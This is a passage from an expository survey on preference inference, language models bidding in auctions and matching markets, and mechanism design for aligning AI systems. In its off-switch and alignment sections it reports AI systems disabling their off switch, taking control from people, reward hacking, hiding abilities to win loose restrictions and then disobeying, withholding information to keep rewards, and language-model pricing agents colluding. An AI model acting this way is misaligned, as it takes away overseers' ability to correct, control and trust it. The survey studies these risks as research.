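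*y* ∉ *C*(*X*, *d*) for every situation in which both *x* and *y* are available.

An option *x* is better for Dana than *y* if she never chooses *y* when she could have *x*. By this criterion, neither the small heater nor the medium one is better for her than the other. But the medium heater is better for her than the large one if she never buys the large one when the medium one is available.

The criterion's rankings can't form a cycle. Suppose it ranked *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*. If a shop offered all three, she could not choose any of them, because a higher-ranked option would always be available, yet she has to choose something. The criterion also never overrules her choices, since nothing in a set ranks above an option she is willing to take from it. Bernheim and Rangel proved that every other criterion with this property leaves more pairs of options unranked.

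Even so, the criterion often gives no answer. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gives the example of someone who would accept various amounts between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on how the question is framed. The criterion implies that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her. A policy that gives her the object for $2 makes her better off, and one that charges her $6 makes her worse off, but at $4 the criterion doesn't determine whether she is better or worse off.

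### Which choices should count?

A mistake produces a conflict between choices only if the person sometimes chooses correctly. Suppose the bidder who values an object at $40 bids $50 in a sealed-bid auction but quits at $40 in an ascending one. She has set two different limits for the same purchase, and the criterion doesn't rank either above the other. If she would bid $50 in every format, her choices don't conflict, and her mistaken bid counts as correct under the criterion.

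Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an economist, before applying the criterion, discard situations in which the person misunderstood the available options or their consequences. She may show the misunderstanding with evidence other than choices, such as a test of the person's knowledge or a brain scan. A choice in a discarded situation counts as a mistake if it conflicts with choices in the remaining ones. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right.

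Bernheim later warned that common definitions of a mistake are circular. Economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with a person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. He avoids the circle by separating ends from means. In his example, Norma likes bananas better than apples and apples better than pears. She picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers bananas in it, but the yellow box contains pears and the red one contains apples. Her choice of box was a mistake because she was wrong about the contents. If she knows what each fruit is like, nobody has grounds for calling her ranking of fruit a mistake.

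This test is harder to apply to the Osaka bidders who knew the auction rules but still bid falsely, because they weren't wrong about any facts. The subscription customer described earlier is harder still, because she may understand everything. One economist may trust her plan to cancel because she wasn't tempted when she made it, while another may trust her decision to put it off when the day comes, because she feels the effort only then. Asking her which choice should count doesn't settle the matter, because her answer is another choice, and she may answer differently at another time.

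Other economists want a theory of how people decide. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin have argued that choices alone cannot identify preferences, and Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue for basing welfare judgements on an explicit model of decision-making. With a correct model, economists could judge whether the subscription was a mistake. Bernheim objects that economists rarely understand decisions well enough to defend one model over another. He also doubts that people have complete "true preferences" for a model to recover, since they may weigh the different sides of an experience against one another only when they have to choose or answer a question.

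### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how little can be inferred from behaviour without such a model. They studied *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine is used to infer a person's *reward function* from what she does. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much she values it. Her behaviour also depends on her *planner*, the procedure that turns her values into actions, including its biases and errors. If *π* is what she does in every situation, a pair (*p*, *R*) of planner and reward function fits her behaviour when *p*(*R*) = *π*.

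Suppose Maya plays chess, attacks too early and usually loses. The machine already knows which move she would make in every position.

| What Maya values | How she chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Winning | looks two moves ahead and overlooks traps |
| Nothing | makes these moves whatever her values are |
| Making exactly these moves | always picks the move she values most |
| Avoiding exactly these moves | always picks the move she values least |

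All four explanations predict the same move in every position, so watching more games can't distinguish them. But the right help depends on which one is true. If Maya wants to win, the machine should teach her to spot traps. If she values making exactly these moves, she already plays perfectly and needs no help. If she wants to avoid these moves, the machine should get her to play almost any other move.

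The three odd explanations fit anyone's behaviour. Let *R_π* be 1 for the action a person actually takes in a situation and 0 for every other action. She could always be maximising *R_π*, or she could value −*R_π* and always pick the worst action. Her planner could also produce the same actions whatever the reward function is. So without assumptions about the planner, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

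Acting cautiously doesn't protect a machine in this position either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit Maya's behaviour are enough to compute her moves, so together they can't be much simpler than a list of rules for those moves. The odd explanations consist of the same rules plus a few lines of code, which makes them about as simple as any explanation can be.

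Reversing an explanation also barely lengthens it. Suppose Maya wants to lose, but her planner reverses her values and then looks two moves ahead as before. This explanation fits her games and is about as simple as the ordinary one. Armstrong and Mindermann proved both results for programming languages in which these operations take little code.

They also argued, but did not prove, that the ordinary explanation is much more complex than the odd ones because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. People disagree about this even when they have seen the same behaviour. In a 1984 study, for example, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same actions. An explanation that seems reasonable to someone therefore contains information about that person's own standards, which isn't in the behaviour. If this argument is wrong, the ordinary explanation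 might be as simple as the odd ones, but simplicity still wouldn't show whether Maya wants to win or lose.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the odd explanations among the best. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would admit mixtures that explain half of Maya's positions in one odd way and half in another.

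Yet people often agree when they judge one another's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would let a machine judge people's aims too.

### Assumptions that make behaviour informative

A common assumption is logit choice, in which people are less likely to make a mistake the more they would lose by it. Suppose a shopper takes tea rather than coffee 73% of the time. Tea may be worth $1 more to her (with *β* = 1), or it may be worth $10 more and her choices are noisier (*β* = 0.1). The shop can find out which by offering her $1 to take coffee. She will then take tea 50% of the time if it was worth $1 more, and 71% if it was worth $10 more. No such test could separate the explanations of Maya's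 chess, because nothing limited what her planner might be.

Errors can even help show how much someone values something. A shopper who never erred would choose tea every time, whether it was worth $1 or $10 more to her than the alternative, so her choices would not show how strongly she preferred it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites a 2021 paper by Chan and colleagues, which showed that irrationality can help a machine infer rewards if the machine models it correctly.

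If the model is wrong, more data can make the inference worse. The subscription customer pays $10 a month to put off $6 worth of effort. A machine that attributes her errors to noise will infer that cancelling takes her more than $10 worth of effort, and each further payment will strengthen that inference. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues addressed this by adding specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, to the model and inferring them together with the person's preferences.

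Economists increasingly take a similar approach. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, describes research that separately models people's welfare and the forces that push them towards unwise decisions. These forces may include preferences that the researcher considers irrelevant to welfare. A researcher who studied the missing scholarships this way would have to decide whether fear of disappointment is part of the applicant's welfare or one of the forces acting against it.

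### Looking inside and asking

Knowing how a person reached a decision can help separate their values from their mistakes. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in the hand, and her choice fits two explanations. She may calculate her chances from the cards and stay in when she expects to win, because she wants the money. Or she may judge her chances from Bob's behaviour and stay in when she expects to lose, because she wants to flatter him by letting him win. An observer who could see her reasoning could tell which explanation is right, but only by knowing which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob. That is easy in a program with labelled variables and much harder in a brain.

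Researchers can also ask people which of their choices were mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with six rules of consistent choice. One is the rule Dana breaks, that an option chosen from three should still be chosen after one of the others is removed. Participants said whether they wanted each rule to make a choice for them, and then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed participants where their choices broke a rule they had adopted, and let them change their choices, give up the rule, do some of both or leave the conflict unresolved.

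About 85% of participants wanted the rules, but only about 10% wanted versions that the researchers had reversed to make them unappealing, so most people weren't agreeing to everything. Those who adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who didn't. When they saw that their choices broke a rule they had adopted, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. By their own judgement, nearly half of the violations were mistakes. They left just over a third of the conflicts in place, which is hard to interpret as either a mistake or a considered rejection of the rule.

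Nielsen and Rehbeck give the revised choices more weight because participants had more information when they made them. This is a reasonable but normative assumption. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the few experiments of this kind all involve some sort of "education" or "preaching", which may change what people think instead of revealing it.

### A machine with an off switch

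A machine that serves someone has to decide when to let her overrule it, so it needs to estimate how often she makes mistakes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed this decision as an *assistance game*, in which a machine tries to achieve whatever a person values but is uncertain what that is. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

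Suppose the action is worth either +3 or −1 to her, and switching off is worth 0. She knows which value the action has, but the machine assigns each a probability of one half. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is 1. If it defers and she never errs, she allows the action only when it is worth +3, so the expected value is 1.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a person who never errs is always at least as good as the alternatives. It is strictly better if the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

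Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *q*. Deferring is then worth

½ × (1 − *q*) × 3 + ½ × *q* × (−1) = 1.5 − 2*q*,

which is more than 1 only if *q* is below 1/4. The more confident the machine is that the action is good, the fewer errors it will tolerate.

| Machine's probability that the action is worth +3 | Value of acting at once | Deferring pays if she errs less than |
| --- | --- | --- |
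| 50% | 1 | 25% of the time |
| 70% | 1.8 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 3.6% |
| 99% | 2.96 | 0.3% |

A machine that is certain defers only to someone who never makes mistakes. Not deferring is sometimes right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

In their own model, the person errs less often when more is at stake. If the machine's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is

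Δ = *σ*² E[*π′*] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π′* is the rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and *C* is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. Deferring is therefore worthwhile when the machine is very unsure and her decisions respond strongly to the action's value.

Building extra doubt into the machine can make it defer more, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that doubt beyond what the evidence justifies makes it less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their analysis also assumes that the machine can learn about her values only from how she uses the switch. If it has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, consult those sources and decide for itself.

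*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considered several kinds of limited human rationality and again found that a machine leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's values. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine instead learns from rewards, over many steps, when to ask for oversight and when to act alone.

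### When the machine misjudges the person

In the earlier example, the action is worth +3 or −1 with equal chance. If the person errs 10% of the time but the machine's estimate is 30%, the machine acts at once and gets 1 on average, instead of the 1.3 it would get by deferring to her. If she errs 40% of the time but the machine's estimate is 10%, it defers and gets 0.7 on average, instead of the 1 it would get by acting at once.

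Deferring also protects her if the machine is wrong about the action. Suppose the action is worth +3 only 10% of the time, but the machine puts the chance at 50%. Acting at once then loses 0.6 on average. Deferring to someone who errs 30% of the time loses only 0.06, even though acting comes out ahead in the machine's own calculation.

The machine could try to estimate her error rate by watching her, but the same problem arises as with Maya. Suppose she switches the machine off half the time.

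| Explanation | Acting at once | Deferring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action is good half the time, and she never errs | 1 | 1.5 |
| The action is always good, and she decides at random | 3 | 1.5 |
| The action is good half the time, and she always errs | 1 | −0.5 |

Each explanation predicts that she will switch the machine off half the time, but the machine should defer to her only if she never errs. More observations of the switch won't show which explanation is right. The machine needs independent evidence of what its actions are worth to her, or an assumption, such as that she is right more often than not.

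A machine that attributes a person's decisions to error may also gain by changing her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that manipulative advertising already does this on a small scale, and that a naive system may then conclude that people really like what they bought. They argue that the best way for a machine to serve an irrational person's preferences would be to take control away from her.

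### Learning from people whose errors change

Recent research drops the assumption that a person's errors follow a fixed pattern. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who estimates a person's values while she is still discovering what she likes, and updates the estimate after each of her actions. Suppose a new customer tries each of a restaurant's ten dishes once and then orders the same one every week. An observer who treats all her orders as error-prone attempts to pick her favourite will overestimate how much she likes the other nine.

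The problem also affects *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a method of training AI systems in which people compare answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Earlier methods set one value of *β* for all of a person's responses, or a lower value for comparisons that seem difficult. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts *β* for each response. If people tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, lowering *β* for every response to that comparison also gives less weight to the people who chose the correct answer, whose judgement is the most useful.

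Such an adjustment requires knowing which responses reflect a bias. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) asks whether behaviour can reveal a user's bias. It considers *confirmation bias*, in which a person learns more from feedback that supports his expectations than from feedback that contradicts them. An AI system that flatters him keeps contrary evidence from him. He may then approve of its answers even if he is wrong, so his approval doesn't show whether he is right.

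## How do AI systems behave as participants?

When people let an AI system bid or apply for them, the rules also have to work with the system making the decisions. Researchers test this much as they tested human bidders in the laboratory. Most tests use *language models*, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The researchers give the model a *prompt*, a text containing the rules, a value for the object and an instruction to maximise profit, and the model replies with a bid.

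### Bidding in auctions

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran auctions among three copies of the same model and compared the bids with human results they reconstructed from published experiments. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average correct bid. The correct bid is two thirds of the bidder's value in the first-price auction and the full value in the others. In the last three rows, the bidders' values tend to be high or low together.

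| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-price | 24.8% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 24.1% | 38.2% | 0.1% |
| Second-price | 5.7% | 8.7% | 3.0% | 9.7% | 54.9% | 0.2% |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3% | 10.7% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 53.1% | 1.4% |
| Ascending, rivals' exits visible | 3.5% | 0.8% | – | 5.7% | – | – |
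| Ascending, rivals' exits hidden | 5.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% | – | – | – |

(A dash means fewer than 30 usable bids.)

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from 2024 or early 2025, did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and better with a clock than with sealed bids, as people do. But they often bid too low where people bid too high. In the ordinary second-price auction, about two thirds of human bids are above the bidder's value, whereas 81% of GPT-4o's clear errors and all of Gemini's were bids below it.

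GPT-5 mini, which reasons at length before it answers, made almost no errors with sealed bids. In the clock auctions, it stated the right strategy but never completed the price-by-price procedure, so it recorded no bids.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had the older models write a short plan before each bid to learn why they bid too little. The most common plan in second-price auctions was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays her own bid. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value on average, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. With three bidders, the equilibrium bids under those rules are two thirds of the value, the full value and twice the value, respectively.

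An ascending clock auction removed most of the error, even though bidders couldn't see their rivals leave. When values ranged up to $49, Gemma 3 27B bid an average of $5.30 too low in sealed-bid auctions and $0.30 too low in clock auctions. GPT-4o's average shortfall fell from $3.30 to $0.50.

Newer models make such small errors in the sealed-bid auction that a clock auction has little to correct. Given the standard description of the sealed-bid auction, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made bids that differed from their values by three cents on average.

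*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found a similar gap between two models from Meta that bid under the same strategy-proof rules. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly its value of 90 in all 30 trials, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Scout's bids had looked less truthful in an earlier run, but only because the program that read the answers sometimes mistook a number in Scout's reasoning for its bid.

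### How wording changes bids

Zhu and colleagues also tried twenty changes to the prompt for the second-price auction. These are some of the results for the four older models, whose errors averaged about $3.20 with the original prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Sets out what happens if the bidder wins and if she loses | $1.29 |
| Says that the bid decides whether she wins, not what she pays | $1.95 |
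| Asks her to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.07 |
| Calls the highest rival bid her "price to win" | $3.55 |
| Asks her to predict what the others will do | $3.93 |
| Tells her to be averse to risk | $4.71 |

The first two changes helped all four models, though the improvements just missed the usual standard of statistical significance after correcting for the number of changes tested. The last change made results worse, even though attitudes to risk don't affect the best bid in this auction.

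The models' plans did not reliably show whether a change had improved the bids. None of the 600 plans written after the second message repeated its point, yet the bids improved. The request to consider worst cases raised the share of plans that mentioned them from 2% to 43% but had no clear effect on bids.

The "price to win" wording follows the descriptions that Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas designed to help people see why honesty is best. Claude Sonnet 5 bid its value exactly with the standard wording, but missed it by $8.70 on average with the new wording. In 145 plans, nearly all written under the new wording, it correctly derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, which was the wrong auction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid correctly. The new wording doesn't contain the phrase "second-highest", so Sonnet 5 may have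 relied on that phrase to recognise the auction.

### Matching and voting

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit ranked lists in markets with five applicants and five places. Every applicant knew everyone's preferences, which makes it easier to find a lie that gets a better place. One of the rules was an *efficiency-adjusted* version of deferred acceptance. In the ordinary version, an applicant can hold a place, cause someone else to be rejected and later lose the place. The adjusted version cancels such holds, which gives applicants better places, but honesty is then not always the best choice.

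| Rule | Strategy-proof? | Honest lists, models | Honest lists, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants choose in random order | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | no | 87% | about 70% |

The two versions of deferred acceptance were tested in the same markets with similar instructions, so their figures are easier to compare than those in the first row. People were more honest under the adjusted version, while the models were more honest under the strategy-proof one.

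Top Trading Cycles didn't fit this pattern. It is strategy-proof, but Gemini was mostly honest under it only 70% to 90% of the time, less often than under the adjusted version of deferred acceptance. GPT-5.2 submitted more false lists when the prompt described job seekers and companies than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules and preferences were the same.

Some of the models' written reasoning included the mechanism's name and its dominant strategy, although the prompts mentioned neither. The models may therefore have been honest partly because their training data discussed these mechanisms, and they may not be honest under a rule that nobody has written about.

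An obviously strategy-proof version of deferred acceptance exists for some school priorities. Zhu and colleagues tested it on the four older models by asking questions such as whether a certain school was the applicant's favourite among those remaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku erred in 8.2% of its decisions and Gemma in 1.4%, while GPT-4o and Gemini made no errors. When the models submitted full lists instead, they misordered between 1% and 8% of the pairs of schools. A wrong answer and a misordered pair are different kinds of error, so these figures don't show which format is better.

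With full lists, explaining to the models that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate" cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 4.2% to 0.2%. Asking them to think about where they would apply after a first rejection raised it to 7.8%.

Much less is known about how AI systems vote. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a test that gives a model its own ranking and everyone else's ballots. A program then checks every ballot the model could cast to see whether misstating its ranking would lead to an outcome it ranks higher. They published baselines for judging later scores, but no results for language models. They found no earlier study that measured the same thing.

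### Are the choices consistent enough to describe as values?

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the value. But a user who asks an AI system to invest her savings may not say how much risk she will accept, and the system then has to choose a level of risk itself. A designer can treat such a system as a participant with a type only if its choices are reasonably consistent.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies Afriat's theorem to AI models. The theorem gives an exact test of whether a buyer's purchases fit some set of values. Choosing basket *x* when basket *y* was affordable reveals that *x* is at least as good as *y* to the buyer, and such comparisons can form chains. The purchases pass the test if and only if, whenever a chain runs from *x* to *y*, the buyer never chose *y* when *x* cost less.

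Suppose an AI system has $10 a day to spend on fruit. On Monday, apples cost $1 and pears $2, and it buys two apples and four pears. On Tuesday, the prices are reversed, and it buys four apples and two pears. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $8, so the two choices imply opposite preferences. A standard index of consistency shrinks the budgets used in these comparisons until the contradictions disappear. Here they disappear at 80% of the budget, so the score is 0.8, compared with 1 for a consistent buyer.

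The evidence on language models is mixed. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models ranked the investments consistently and almost never chose one that was worse in both respects. All were risk-averse, to a degree that varied by developer. But how much a model favoured an option could change when the option was moved to a different place in the list, or when a third option was added that was plainly worse than another, much as the large heater affected Dana's choice.

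These shifts are easy to measure because language models follow the logit formula exactly. The model's score for each possible next word or symbol serves as the option's value, and a setting called *temperature* controls the noise. At a temperature of 1, a model that scores option A 2 points above B picks A over B 88% of the time. If an irrelevant third option cuts the lead to 1 point, the figure falls to 73%, but A is still more likely than B. The order changes only if the two scores were already close.

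So values describe these models' rankings better than the strength of their preferences. Even the rankings may not carry over to other settings, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that the results of consistency tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. A model's attitude to risk may also be consistent but differ from its user's. Buchanan and Foster trained one model to have a chosen attitude to risk, which would let a user replace the default.

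### Selling to a buyer who learns

Many automated bidders try different bids, record the results and move towards the bids that have worked, without reasoning about the rules. Designers of such algorithms often aim for low *regret*, which is the difference between what the algorithm earned and what the best single option would have earned if chosen in every round. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero.

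Mark Braverman and colleagues showed in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) that this often doesn't protect against a bad deal. They studied *mean-based* algorithms, which nearly always choose the option with the best total so far. Many common algorithms are mean-based, including one that applies the logit formula to past totals.

Suppose a seller offers an object in each of 120 rounds. In each round, the object is worth $20 or $40 to the buyer, with equal probability. For each of the two values, the buyer's algorithm keeps a running total of what she would have earned by buying in every round so far at that value. The algorithm buys in the first round and whenever the total for her current value is positive. The seller gives the object away for the first 60 rounds and then charges $80.

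| Rounds | Price | Total when the value is $20 | Total when the value is $40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–60 | free | rises to $1,200 | rises to $2,400 |
| 61–80 | $80 | falls to zero | falls to $1,600 |
| 81–120 | $80 | negative, so she doesn't buy | falls to zero |

The seller collects $80 in each of the 20 rounds after the free period, and then in about half of the last 40, for a total of about $3,200. The object is worth $3,600 to the buyer over all 120 rounds, so the seller takes 89% of its value. He would earn only $2,400 with the best fixed price, which is either $20 or $40. If he gave the object away for 90% of a long series of rounds and charged $400 in the rest, he would take about 98%.

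The buyer gains nothing overall and has no regret, because at a value of $40, always buying and never buying would also have earned her nothing. She would have earned more by stopping when the free offer ended, but regret compares her only with options that stay the same throughout.

Braverman and colleagues proved that a seller can earn as close as he likes to the buyer's full expected value whenever she uses a mean-based algorithm. The scheme relies on her sometimes paying more than the object is worth to her. If the seller may use only auctions in which bidding above one's value never helps, he can still earn more than the best truthful auction would bring, but possibly far less than her full expected value. He also has to be right about which algorithm she uses, because a buyer who looked ahead would take the 60 free objects and leave.

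Braverman and colleagues constructed a no-regret algorithm that limits the seller's revenue to what Myerson's optimal auction would earn in each round, plus an amount that becomes negligible per round. It also takes into account what the buyer would have gained by acting as she does when her value is lower. In the example, if her value is $40 but she acts as she does when it is $20, she buys in the first 80 rounds and then stops. She would get $3,200 of value for $1,600, so the algorithm learns to stop.

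### When learning bidders keep prices low

Learning can also hurt the seller. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz simulated repeated auctions between bidders that used *Q-learning*. A Q-learning bidder estimates the payoff from each possible bid, usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries others. The bidders often settled on low bids in first-price auctions, as if they had agreed to, but not in second-price auctions.

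Suppose two bidders each value an object at $40 and bid $10. Each wins half the time and earns an average of $15 a round. In a second-price auction, a bidder who tries any higher bid wins, still pays $10 and earns $30. In a first-price auction, a higher bid earns her more than $15 only if it is below $25, and a bid just above $10 earns the most. Experimenting with different bids therefore pushes bids up strongly in the second-price auction. In the first-price auction, it favours outbidding the rival by a small step, which helps the bidders return to low bids after a disturbance. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that first-price bidding became more competitive when the seller told bidders the lowest bid that would have won.

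*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) objects that the comparison between auction formats relies entirely on Q-learning, so the result may reflect the algorithm rather than the auction. A seller who doesn't know which algorithms her bidders use should treat the result as a warning about first-price auctions, not a forecast.

Language models can reach similar results without any instruction to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models setting prices for competing firms soon charged above competitive levels, and that its findings extend to auctions. Harmless-looking phrases in the prompt affected how far prices rose. In the auction experiments, one prompt included a statement that lower bids mean lower payments, and another that higher bids are more likely to win. Both statements are true, but they emphasize different effects of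 a bid. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Which advice carries over?

The case for strategy-proof rules is at least as strong for AI systems as for people. A designer who accepts a manipulable rule because she expects few participants to notice takes a bigger risk with language models. Under the rule that Boston's schools once used, the language models that Hoshino and colleagues tested often submitted false preference lists, and those that did often got better places as a result. But a strategy-proof auction doesn't protect a learning algorithm from a seller who changes the terms over time, so someone who delegates repeated purchases to an algorithm also needs to know how it learns.

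Clock formats are useful for weaker models, but a designer should first check that the model can get through a long series of small decisions. A short explanation of why honesty is safe is simpler and often works. The designer should test the exact wording on each model and look at the resulting bids, since a description meant to help people can mislead a capable model.

Designers can also use language models to try out rules intended for people. In a simulated online marketplace, Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4o placed 63% of its decisive bids in the last period when the auction had a fixed end, but only 7% when late bids extended it. Human bidders on eBay and Amazon showed the same difference. GPT-4o is useful for such trials because it makes mistakes in roughly the same places as people. GPT-5 mini bids almost perfectly in both first-price and second-price auctions, so designers can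 learn little from its bids about which format people would find harder.

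## How can rules govern an AI whose aims and abilities are unknown?

In the auction experiments, researchers told an AI system what an object was worth and asked only for a bid. A company that lets an AI system manage a budget has a harder problem, because the system spends the money itself and the company may not know what the system will try to achieve or everything it can do.

### Rewards have gaps, as contracts do

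Developers often steer an AI system with a reward function, and training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares writing a reward function to writing a worker's contract. A complete contract would set the worker's pay for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts nearly always leave something out. For example, a buyer who agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered on Tuesday doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, but the agreement doesn't rule them out. Similarly, OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

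Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, courts can't verify every fact, and some terms cost more to draft or enforce than they are worth. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in AI to each of these causes. For example, developers can't reward a goal that no known training method can teach, just as a contract can't depend on something no court can check. Some gaps are deliberate, because people plan to renegotiate a contract, or revise a reward function, once they know more. They conclude that flawed reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable.

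A worker brings his own aims to a job, whereas developers choose an AI system's goal. The system can still come into conflict with its developers because it pursues the reward function as written, which may not match what they intended. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system *weakly strategic* if it scores well on that function while leaving people worse off, as the boat-racing system did. A *strongly strategic* system might also manipulate people or rewrite its own reward function. If a system can predict that its developers will change its rewards, it may withhold information to keep the current ones.

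Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill in the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would like AI systems to learn to fill gaps in a similar way. Mechanism designers instead take the difference between an AI's aims and people's aims as given, and look for rules that limit the damage.

### What an AI can hide

In September 2026, the economists Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris set out such a theory in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, which they describe as preliminary. In their theory, an AI system's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, its beliefs and the information it will receive. The designer assigns probabilities to the possible types. The employer in Carroll's model also didn't know everything her worker could do, but she guarded against the worst case instead.

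The theory assumes that a system can conceal an ability but can't fake one. A strong chess program can lose on purpose, for example, so a test result shows only the least that a program can do. This is an example of *partial verification*, the idea that participants can make some false claims but not others, which Bergemann, Koh and Morris take from a 1986 paper by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont.

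Partial verification can make the designer's job easier. Suppose a company has strong and weak delivery robots, and both prefer a shortcut to the main road. In units of reward, the shortcut is worth 8 more to a strong robot and 5 more to a weak one. Strong robots damage the shortcut, so the company wants them on the main road and the weak ones on the shortcut. If each kind could pass as the other, no reward for using the main road would achieve this, because it would have to be at least 8 to attract the strong robots and at most 5 to keep the weak ones on the shortcut. But if only strong robots can lift a test load, the company can offer a reward of 9 to robots that lift it and use the main road. A strong robot then has no reason to hide its strength, and a weak one can't claim the reward.

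More generally, the reward scheme fails if a group of types could each take the next one's place in a loop and gain in total. In the example, a strong robot gains 8 from the swap and a weak one loses 5, for a total gain of 3. Bergemann, Koh and Morris show that the only loops that matter are those in which each type can pass as the next. The load test rules out this loop because weak robots can't pass as strong. A similar condition applies to what a system learns after reporting, because the system must also be willing to use that information as the designer wants.

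### Honesty and obedience

In the model, the system first makes a report, and the designer recommends a plan. The system then learns more about its situation and acts. The report can be anything the designer responds to before giving the system more freedom, such as a test score, an interview or the system's record during a trial period.

An auctioneer only needs honest bids, because he decides who gets the object. An AI system must also follow the designer's recommendation. It might report honestly and then disobey, or it might lie and disobey, for example by appearing weak to get loose restrictions and then doing something the designer thought it couldn't do. A reward that prevents lying alone and disobedience alone may not prevent the two together.

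The revelation principle still holds, by much the same proof as before. The direct mechanism now also recommends the action the reported type would have taken in the original mechanism, so a system that could gain by misreporting and disobeying could also have gained by deviating in the original.

This argument requires that if one type of system can pass as a second, and the second can pass as a third, then the first can also pass as the third. Suppose instead that strong systems can pass as medium and medium ones as weak, but strong ones can't pass as weak. A designer could then give medium systems a benefit that strong ones couldn't get, by letting medium systems claim it by reporting "weak". In an honest version, medium systems would report "medium" and strong systems could do the same, so no honest mechanism could give the benefit to medium systems while keeping it from strong ones.

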